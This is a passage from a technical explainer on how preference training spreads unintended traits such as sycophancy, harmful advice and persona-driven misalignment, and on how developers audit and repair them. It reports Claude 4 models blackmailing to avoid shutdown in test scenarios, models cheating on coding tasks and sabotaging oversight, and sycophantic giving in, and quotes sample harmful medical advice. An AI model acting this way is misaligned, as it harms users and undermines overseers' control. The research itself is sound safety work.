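This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log[p_C(y) / p_R(y)] as the score. The score that best explains the labels is therefore higher for whatever C writes more often than R, whether or not it is an improvement. If the same holds when a user objects, giving in should score about log(s_C / s_R), where s_C and s_R are the two models' sycophancy rates. For the two Qwen models, this is log 22.5, or about 3.1.

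The step to those conversations is a leap, because the pairs hardly ever contain an objection. To test it, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on the same prompts with responses from different pairs of source models. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy (R² = 0.76). Some of the results, for a model that started at 12.5%:

| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Sycophancy of the two sources | Sycophancy after DPO |
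|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 6.7% and 0.6% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 6.7% and 5.3% | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6% and 13.6% | 0.6% |

Larger models are often both more capable and more sycophantic, so the log-ratio might only reflect the gap in capability. The OLMo 2 rows are evidence against this, because the smaller model is more sycophantic and choosing its responses raised the rate, while choosing the larger model's responses did not. But with Qwen3 14B and 4B, choosing the 14B model's responses nearly doubled the rate, even though it is slightly less sycophantic than the 4B model. Some other difference between large and small Qwen models must matter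 too, and a correlation over 15 runs can't identify it.

In the first row, the trained model became far more sycophantic than either of its sources. Training on the contrast between two sources can cause this because it exaggerates their differences, whereas imitation would not be expected to. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT model on only the chosen responses from the full dataset, the sycophancy rate rose to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that use both good and bad examples, including KTO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO, raised it to between 32% and 45%, though two of the higher figures are unreliable because those models often gave no readable answer. Changing the loss function is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

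The cleanest comparison uses the prompts from Tülu 3 and shows that the source of the responses made the difference. Tülu 3's official DPO stage, which used responses from many models and an AI judge, lowered sycophancy from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but took the responses from the two Qwen models, DPO raised sycophancy to 27%.

The effect also grew with the amount of data. Olmo 3 reached 14% after training on a random 10,000 of the two-model pairs, 27% after 50,000, and 33% after 100,000. This is what one would expect if a great many pairs each carried a faint signal, and attempts to filter out the responsible pairs failed.

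The size of the effect depends a lot on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it, so there was almost no room for an increase. Even Qwen3 0.6B, which hardly ever yields to a vague objection, gave in to 59% of these specific ones. Differences in how the user objects may explain why Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only about 3 points at the same stage. All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, so it is still unclear how much more sycophantic a larger assistant would become in ordinary conversation.

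### Reward models that prefer harmful advice

The developers of ChatGPT and Olmo 3 were trying to reward good responses. In October 2026, Puri and Prakash reversed the labels on purpose to see how far the damage would spread. They used two strong public reward models with 8 billion parameters each, one built from Llama 3.1 and the other from Qwen3.

Each reward model learned from 1,000 pairs in a single field, either medicine or personal finance, with the harmful response labelled as chosen. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. Both responses identify a probable febrile seizure. The rejected one advises having the child seen that day to rule out something serious, while the chosen one says there is usually no need to hurry to the emergency department. The two responses in each pair were similar in length and hedged about equally. The user never stated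 a belief or a plan, so the reward model couldn't learn to prefer agreement instead of harm.

Puri and Prakash tested the reward models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, written by a different AI model from the one that wrote the training pairs. Before fine-tuning, neither reward model scored the harmful response higher in any pair. The Llama-based one did so in 86.0% of pairs from the other seven fields after training on medicine and 97.3% after training on finance. Medical training reversed the ranking in every pair about home safety but in only 55% of those about relationships.

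As a control, they trained the same reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the more polite one was preferred. It then preferred the harmful response in 9.5% of the test pairs, a far lower rate. The control was imperfect, because the polite responses also hedged more and were less specific, and the harmful responses in the test happened to hedge more than the sound ones.

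The preference for harm was weaker on questions less similar to those in training. Puri and Prakash wrote 800 pairs of answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the assistant would do as ruler of the world. The Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 17% of these pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. It had mostly learned to prefer bad practical advice. On a question from someone fed up with a husband, it chose the harmful answer in 69% of pairs after medical training and 90% after financial training, compared with 0% and 3% on a question about historical figures.

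### Shrinking the gap before reversing it

A reward model computes its score from a single internal vector, which let Puri and Prakash follow the reversal. At the start, the Llama-based model scored sound advice an average of 37 points above harmful advice. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the lead had fallen to 8 or 9 points. By the end, harmful advice was ahead by about 3. The politeness training also cut sound advice's lead to about 3 points but did not reverse it.

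Narrow fine-tuning of any kind therefore seems to push the vectors for good and bad advice together. In the Llama-based model, the angle between them fell from 28° to about 4°, whether the labels were harmful or polite. Once the vectors are that close, harmful labels need to turn them only slightly to reverse the order. Puri and Prakash have not shown that the vectors must move closer together for the order to reverse. They suggest testing this with a penalty that preserves the original gap.

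A smaller gap between the scores for sound and harmful advice matters even if sound advice still scores higher. At the same β, a lead of 3 points discourages harmful advice much less than a lead of 37. An accuracy test would miss this because it checks only which response scores higher. The gap between sound and harmful advice shrank by a factor of 12, while gaps between other kinds of response shrank by a factor of three to six. Part of the change is therefore a general change of scale, and a smaller β would offset only this part. A developer who fine-tunes a reward model for a harmless purpose should compare these gaps before and after.

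### The same pairs in a language model

Puri and Prakash also used the 1,000 pairs to train the language models from which the two reward models had been built. SFT imitated the harmful responses, and DPO used both responses. To compare the results, they measured how often each language model gave the harmful text a higher average probability per token than the sound text:

| Model | Built from Llama 3.1 8B | Built from Qwen3 8B |
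|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| After SFT | 54.2–56.1% | 46.3–47.4% |
| After DPO | 66.8–71.2% | 30.0–30.9% |
| Reward model | 87.6–97.6% | 91.5–95.7% |

The reward models changed most, but the comparison is a little unfair to them because scoring responses is their whole job, whereas language models are used to write text, not to judge which of two texts is more probable. The order was different for the text the language models wrote. On the eight open-ended questions, 1.2–8% of the answers were misaligned after SFT and none of 800 were after DPO, although DPO had made the Llama model favour harmful text in about two thirds of the pairs.

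The two measurements can disagree because another model wrote both texts in each pair. The harmful text can become more likely than the sound one while both remain far less likely than the language model's usual answers. With more pairs or a smaller β, DPO might well have changed the answers too.

This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues, who found that DPO spread an unwanted behaviour more than imitation did, but the training data differed. Their chosen responses were ordinary helpful ones with little sycophancy, and the signal lay in how they differed from the rejected ones. Here the chosen responses were themselves harmful, so imitating them was enough. The amount of data also differed by a factor of more than 100. Which method is safer depends on whether the problem is in the chosen responses themselves or in how they differ from the rejected ones.

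Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on the reversed reward models. Such a policy would probably learn to give harmful advice, but how widely it would do so is unknown. Both reward models came from the same developer, and nearly every result comes from a single run.

### How weak correlations add up

Shared parameters allow changes to spread, but they don't explain why ordinary-looking pairs all push the model in the same direction. Aden-Ali and colleagues propose a mechanism in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), and Shetty, Syla and Li (2026) derive it step by step in lecture notes of the same title.

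The theory assumes that a model's log-probabilities are close to linear. For a system prompt s, a user's prompt p and a response r,

log π(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers representing the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) is an equally long list representing the prompt and response together. According to Shetty and colleagues, about 10,000 numbers capture much of the structure. A system prompt such as "You really love owls" moves the model from φ(no system prompt) to φ(s), a movement labeled v.

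Fine-tuning also moves the model in this space, in the direction that the training examples add up to. A preference pair contributes the difference between its two responses, and its overlap with the owl direction is

v · [ψ(p, chosen) − ψ(p, rejected)] ≈ log [π(chosen | p, s) / π(rejected | p, s)] − log [π(chosen | p) / π(rejected | p)]

The right-hand side is how much the system prompt would strengthen the model's leaning towards the chosen response. It can be slightly positive even for a pair about tax law that never mentions an animal. If the overlap is positive on average across the dataset, training moves the model towards behaving as if it had the system prompt.

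Such a signal can be invisible in any one pair. Suppose, for example, that the overlap averages 0.01 and varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1. A single pair would lean towards owls about 50.4% of the time, which nobody could notice by reading that pair. But over n independent pairs, the total lean grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only with √n. After 100 pairs, the lean is 1 and the variation is 10. After 125,000 pairs, the lean is 1,250 and the variation is about 354.

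This fits the way Olmo 3's sycophancy grew with the number of pairs. It would also explain how a judge's liking for something unrelated to the responses can pass to the trained model through the labels alone, as Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*.

The theory assumes that the representations ψ stay nearly fixed during training and are roughly the same in different models. It predicts the direction in which a model moves, but not how far. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that pairs from real datasets could give models specific preferences or a new persona, but the researchers had selected those pairs for that purpose. The result doesn't show how often unselected data has such effects, and Olmo 3 is one of the few documented cases where it did.

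### Persona features

Another explanation concerns what the model already learned in pretraining, and comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes and it began giving malicious answers to questions that weren't about code.

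Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. After fine-tuning on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested options such as robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

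Reinforcement learning, which is closer to preference training than fine-tuning on written examples is, produced the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with an AI grader that rewarded wrong answers in one area, and the model became misaligned in others. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example of bad behaviour. The model still became broadly misaligned, which suggests that such misalignment is easy to learn, perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

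They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after training on bad advice, then artificially strengthened each one to see its effect. Ten strongly influenced misalignment, and the most influential appeared to represent a toxic persona. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed their misbehaviour.

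On this account, training on harmful medical advice strengthens the model's representation of the kind of character who would give it, and who would also give bad advice about money. The reasoning models sometimes named this character, and one wrote about having a "bad boy persona".

A model could in principle learn to be harmful in only one field. Puri and Prakash cite work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that this narrow solution exists, but that a broad solution, in which the model is harmful across fields, fits the training data better for the same size of parameter change. Training that favors the smallest sufficient change will therefore tend to produce the broad solution.

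The evidence is strongest for artificial data in which every example is bad. When Wang and colleagues had a model learn to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. They did not study sycophancy or verbal tics. OpenAI's reward may have strengthened a nerdy persona fond of goblins, but nobody has published a test of that.

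### When intended changes stay narrow

Deliberate alignment training often doesn't spread to new settings, even though stray habits spread easily. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced a shutdown. Nearly all the data meant to make these models helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat RLHF data without tool use. That had been enough for a chatbot, but the good behaviour did not fully carry over when the model acted as an agent. Adding tool definitions to the same training prompts substantially reduced the problem, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

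To reduce misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptations similar to those in the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, but training directly on scenarios like the test did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits.

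Training on a different task, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked better. This training matched the best result on the test with about a 28th of the data, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was essential. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Most of these experiments used SFT, so they are only indirect evidence about preference training.

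Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on documents about systems that behave badly. The two copies differed as expected on questions close to the documents, but they showed little consistent difference in more realistic chats and no overall difference in tasks where the model acted as an agent.

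These findings conflict less with the three cases than they seem to. A bad habit counts as having spread if it appears anywhere it shouldn't, while alignment training succeeds only if it works everywhere it matters. Goblins stayed far more common in Nerdy responses than in others, and the reversed reward models mostly kept their old preferences on open-ended questions. An alignment method that generalised only this much would seem disappointingly narrow. Surprising results are also more likely to be published, so a habit that appears only on the prompts it came from is unlikely to get its own report.

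Intended changes can also spread beyond the prompts used in training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

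How far a change spreads also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discussed different sets of intended values, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents. A developer who knows only the preference pairs therefore can't predict everything a model will learn from them.

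## Finding and repairing unintended changes

Anyone who has to approve a trained model should have the checkpoint from before each training stage, a record of which model wrote each response in the preference data, and a set of prompts that training never uses. All three are easy to keep but hard to recreate later. Without the earlier checkpoint, for instance, nobody can tell whether preference training caused a habit or only failed to remove it.

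### Checking what the pairs reward

If the developer suspects a trait, the most direct check is to have the reward model score responses to the same prompt with and without that trait. Shapira and colleagues did this with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt, and the same method should work for hedging, flattery or a verbal habit. The developer should compare the average scores and also the averages of exp(r/β), where r is the score and β is the value planned for training, because a few very high scores can decide the outcome when optimization is strong. DPO has no separate reward model, but a developer can fit one to the same preference pairs for this check.

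Telling a model to show a trait may also change its tone, so a comparison could measure the effects of both. OpenAI avoided this when it investigated the goblins by comparing outputs that the model had already produced during training. This method takes more samples when the trait is rare. If 1% of responses show it, the developer needs about 6,400 samples to find 64 examples.

Other methods look for traits that nobody has named in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) represent the meaning of each response as a vector and take the difference between the two vectors in each pair. A sparse autoencoder then breaks these differences into 32 features, about four of which are active in any pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression that holds length constant estimates how much the feature affects a response's chance of winning.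 In votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, and Markdown formatting raised it by 19. In Anthropic's data, responses that complied with violent or illegal requests won less often, so a developer who mixes the two datasets may be training on contradictory labels. The features captured about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict, so the list is incomplete.

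Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested whether this kind of audit predicts what training will do. They used Olmo 3's preference data and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Within groups of pairs on similar topics, they measured which of the model's internal features were more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones, then ran DPO and compared the model's responses before and after. The predictions explained most of the variation in how much each feature changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), probably because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

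The audit indicated that some pairs taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the model did score lower on a safety test after DPO. But Bhalla and colleagues measured the feature changes on prompts from the preference dataset, so the high R² doesn't show that an audit can predict changes on unrelated prompts.

A dataset can also carry a trait that no single pair shows. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the system prompt that would make an untrained model fit the data best. They optimise a string of vectors in place of the prompt, ask the model to put those vectors into words, and keep the sentences that fit the data best. When the data were only number sequences written by a model told to love a certain animal, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the animal. The method also recovered descriptions of sycophancy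 and misalignment from real preference pairs, but the researchers had selected those pairs to carry the trait, which makes it easier to find than in an ordinary dataset.

### Testing the source models

Searching Olmo 3's preference data for agreement with users would not have revealed a problem, because the chosen responses agreed slightly less often than the rejected ones. Testing the two Qwen models that wrote half of the pairs would have revealed it. The developer should therefore run the same behavioural tests on every model that supplies responses, and compare the rates for the models on the chosen side with those for the models on the rejected side.

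For a pool of models, Blank and colleagues average the models' rates, weighting each by the number of responses the model supplied. Suppose 60% of the chosen responses come from a model that abandons correct answers 10% of the time, and 40% from one that does so 5% of the time. The chosen side then averages 8%. If the rejected side averages 6%, the log-ratio is log(8/6), or 0.29, compared with 3.1 for the two Qwen models. A low ratio is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the data, because the ratio left unexplained about a quarter of the variation between the models Blank and colleagues trained. The test also covers only the habits that someone thought to measure.

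### Measurements during training

Developers usually watch the loss, the average reward, and how accurately the model ranks unseen pairs. All of these can improve while the model's text gets worse, so a few other measurements belong on the same chart:

| Measurement | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Sample from the current model and average the log-ratio to the reference model, on training prompts and on others | A sudden jump, or a rise on unrelated prompts as large as on training prompts |
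| Length | Average tokens per response on a fixed set of prompts | Reward rises overall but not among responses of equal length |
| Variety | Sample several responses per prompt and count the distinct meanings | The count falls on prompts with many good answers |
| Probability of chosen responses | Average log-probability per token on pairs kept out of training | Chosen and rejected responses both fall steeply |

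DPO routinely lowers the log-probability of chosen responses somewhat, but a drop of 15 nats or more per token is a reason to stop and read samples. The runs that ended in endless repetition had drops this large.

If the developer suspects a particular trait, the chart should also show how often it appears, with separate rates for prompts where training rewards it and prompts where it doesn't. OpenAI plotted these two rates separately and found that mentions of goblins were spreading beyond the Nerdy personality.

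### Comparing checkpoints

After training, the developer should run the models from before and after the stage on the same varied set of prompts. For example, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO. Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier version still refused, but the DPO version complied in 95% of 100 attempts. A safety test with only plain harmful requests would have missed this. The researchers found it in a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

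The prompts should also include conversations of several turns, since a model can only back down after someone has objected. There should be enough prompts to detect small changes and rare behaviours. If a model backs down 12% of the time, a test with 1,000 conversations per checkpoint can't reliably distinguish a rise of less than about 3 percentage points from chance. A behaviour that appears in one response in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples.

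### Automated searches for differences

Comparisons like these only cover behaviour that someone decided to test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate the search for the rest:

1. They group related prompts and have both models answer them.
2. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and states how the two models differ.
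3. A second language model sees this statement and single answers to new prompts, without being told who wrote them, and rates which model each answer fits.
4. They keep the statement if the ratings separate the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of statements tested.

The correction limits the expected share of false findings among the reported differences to 5%.

To measure how much the search misses, Pope and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas in turn and ran the search four times for each. The search identified the persona in every run, on average from 65% of the prompt groups. Nearly all the statements from the other groups also passed the test, but they described related, less specific traits. A statement that passes is therefore good evidence that the models differ, though it may not describe the difference exactly.

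They also tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, which should have changed little else. None of 135 statements based on personality questions passed, but about 10 of 50 based on prompts about named people and things did. Those statements described vaguer and less accurate answers. Ten small factual edits to a Llama 3 model hardly changed its answers to yes-or-no personality questions, but they found in their search that it now drifted into talking about Albania and the USSR. Each statement cost about $0.09 to produce and test, or about $18 for the 200 statements for one model.

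None of their real cases involved preference training, and the personas were stronger than most side effects are likely to be. The search uses typical answers to single prompts, so it can miss rare failures and would probably have missed Olmo 3's tendency to back down. It takes few resources to add to targeted tests, but it can't replace them.

### Penalising the trait

Once the developer has found an unwanted trait, one repair is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. The corrected reward is

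r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

where A is 1 if the response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. With m₁ and m₀ as the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting responses, the penalty is

λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing response by exp(−λ/β), which equals m₀/m₁. Agreeing and correcting responses then have the same average weight, so ideal training leaves the balance between them unchanged. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, this one is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy, so it sacrifices as little as possible of whatever else the reward teaches.

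Suppose correcting responses always score 0.5, and agreeing responses score 0 or 1 equally often. Both averages are 0.5, so comparing only averages would reveal no problem. But at β = 0.25, ideal training would raise agreement from 30% to 62%, and preventing this requires a penalty of 0.33 on agreeing responses. At β = 1, agreement would rise only to 33%, and a penalty of 0.12 would prevent it. The developer has to recalculate the penalty whenever β changes.

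Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction in a full training run. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they suggest one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. Either version needs an automatic way to detect agreement with the false belief, and the model may learn to endorse the belief in ways the detector misses. The correction also doesn't remove any sycophancy the model had before this training.

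A cruder penalty has reduced sycophancy in practice. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to recognise sycophantic responses. They subtracted its score from the reward, weighted so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward did among responses to the same prompt. They then asked for feedback on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like or dislike each one, and picked the highest-scoring response from up to 32 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion under the original reward and less under the corrected one. The experiment used best-of-N sampling with an older model, and they left the effect on general response quality to later work.

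Bhalla and colleagues tested penalties and three alternatives during actual training. They planted five traits, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and talk of goblins, by altering the data for 5% of prompts. They then trained with a penalty on the trait, with the model's internal activity shifted towards the trait, with the tokens that expressed it left out, or with an added prompt that explained it. In the last method, called inoculation prompting, the prompt already accounts for the trait, so training tends to build less of it into the parameters, and the developer removes the prompt afterwards. All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits, although leaving out tokens was less reliable when a trait ran through the whole response.

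They also applied these methods to a real side effect: training on Olmo 3's preference pairs makes a model use more bold text, emojis and tables. Penalties and token filtering most consistently returned formatting to its pre-DPO level, and they mostly preserved accuracy. How well they worked depended a lot on the classifier used to detect the formatting.

### Correcting for length

Length is easier to penalise, because counting tokens needs no classifier. The developer subtracts λ · L from the reward, where L is the number of tokens in the response. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty gives the loss

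−log σ(β · Δ + λ · (L_chosen − L_rejected))

The added term accounts for the part of the label that length alone would predict. Suppose an extra 100 tokens raises the odds of winning by 28% between responses of equal quality. Then λ is log(1.28)/100, or about 0.0025 per token. At the start of training, a pair has a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5 if its chosen response is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.62 if it is 200 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter response won. Bhalla and colleagues mention that Park and colleagues used a length-control loss in 2024 to stop responses from growing.

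λ is hard to choose. Longer responses often win because they contain more useful information, and a λ estimated from all pairs would penalise this information too. Developers can check for this by comparing the corrected and uncorrected models on questions that need long answers.

### A larger β or a shorter run

Using a larger β or an earlier checkpoint reduces every side effect that grows with optimisation and needs no detector, but it usually reduces the benefit too. In the earlier example of caveats that came along with correct answers, raising β from 0.25 to 1 undoes about half of both the rise in caveats and the gain in accuracy. Blank and colleagues similarly found that as they added training pairs for Olmo 3, sycophancy grew along almost the same curve as the model's ability to rank the pairs, so the model never learned the preferences without the side effect.

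Stopping training earlier is more worthwhile if over-optimisation has already set in. It also helps with traits that start out rare, since these may hardly change until optimisation is strong. Developers can look for a good stopping point by testing several saved checkpoints, which requires no extra training.

### Changing the source models

Blank and colleagues recommend that the chosen and rejected responses come from models with similar levels of sycophancy. In practice, this means having a judge choose among responses from a large pool of models. On Tülu 3's prompts, using such a pool avoided the rise in sycophancy that the two Qwen models caused. But the judged half of Olmo 3's data still raised sycophancy, perhaps because stronger models win more comparisons and tend to be more sycophantic.

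Pooling responses from several models and having a judge rank them can introduce other faults. OLMo 2's preference pairs came from 20 models, with GPT-4o as judge, and they taught the model to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. When Goodfire dropped every pair that involved any of four models, this behaviour fell by 84% with no loss on grade-school mathematics. Identifying the four was hard because each of Goodfire's ranking methods picked a different set, and Goodfire had to retrain the model to find out which set worked best.

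### Where filtering works

Goodfire also looked for the training pairs responsible. They took 150 prompts on which only the DPO version complied, and averaged the difference in internal activity between its responses and those of the earlier version. They then ranked all 378,000 pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matched this pattern. The highest-ranked pairs included some in which the chosen response complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused.

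Dropping the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, more than dropping pairs ranked by an AI judge or by gradients. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for the AI judge and $320 for the gradient method, excluding retraining. The model's performance in mathematics and instruction following hardly changed, but it refused slightly more harmless requests. Swapping the labels on these pairs instead of dropping them reduced the behaviour by 78% but slightly lowered the mathematics score. Movva and colleagues similarly relabelled the LMArena pairs that rewarded harmful compliance, which improved a reward model's safety score by 37% without lowering its overall score.

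Blank and colleagues used Goodfire's method on Olmo 3's sycophancy, and it failed. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had similar trouble with supervised fine-tuning. They ranked 25,000 examples by their apparent influence on seven behaviours and retrained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model without the top ones:

| Behaviour | What the researchers removed | Result | Source |
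|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction | 30,000 of 378,000 preference pairs | Down 63% | Goodfire |
| Abandoning correct answers | Up to 60,000 of 260,000 preference pairs | Little or no change | Blank and colleagues |
| Bold text, validating feelings, presenting both sides and similar habits | 10% of fine-tuning examples | Mostly no better than random removal | Rosser and Lee |
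| Refusing harmful requests | 10% of fine-tuning examples | Clearly reduced | Rosser and Lee |
| Misaligned answers learned from risky financial advice | 6,000 of 12,000 fine-tuning examples | From 18.7% to 0% | Rosser and Lee |

Filtering worked when a limited set of examples visibly taught the behaviour. In the last row, half of the examples were bad advice, and an AI judge found 97% of them. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that training on only the safest 5% of a fine-tuning dataset preserved the model's capabilities and kept its score for harmful behaviour much lower.

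Filtering failed for at least two reasons. In Olmo 3's preference data, the signal was spread thinly over nearly all the pairs. About 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer who drops 60,000 of the 260,000 still has far more than enough. In Rosser and Lee's experiments, the behaviour probably came from an earlier stage. Training only on coding problems still produced most of the habits, and deleting every bold marker from the examples didn't make the model use bold less often. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned to act as a typical assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning brought this out. Their training runs were small and cheap, so filtering might work better at full scale.

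A developer can test whether a signal is spread thinly across the preference data before paying for a full retraining. Blank and colleagues trained one model on the 25,000 pairs that a selection method rated most sycophantic and another on 25,000 random pairs. With Olmo 3's own settings, the two models were equally sycophantic. If the results are this close, filtering is unlikely to help, and changing the source models is a better use of the budget.

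### OpenAI's goblin repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after it launched GPT-5.4, and goblin mentions in one version of that model then dropped. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that had favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them. A word filter suits this kind of habit because the words are easy to find. But it can remove legitimate uses too, and most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so developers should read examples before filtering.

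These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them. The instruction changed what users saw but not the model, and OpenAI published a command that removes it. OpenAI's account has no results from a model trained after the fixes, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

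### Checklist before approval

1. Keep the checkpoint from before each stage, and record which model wrote every response.
2. Score responses with and without each suspected trait, at the β planned for training.
3. Test the source models for the same traits, and compare the chosen side with the rejected side.
4. During training, track KL divergence, length, variety and the probability of chosen responses, and read samples regularly.
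5. Compare the checkpoints on unrelated prompts, including long conversations and requests with added instructions.
6. Run an automated search for differences, then confirm each finding on new prompts.
7. Before filtering, check that the suspect examples teach the trait more strongly than random ones.
8. After any repair, repeat all the tests, including those for abilities the repair might have damaged.
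9. Check whether the next model has already started training on the same data or reward.
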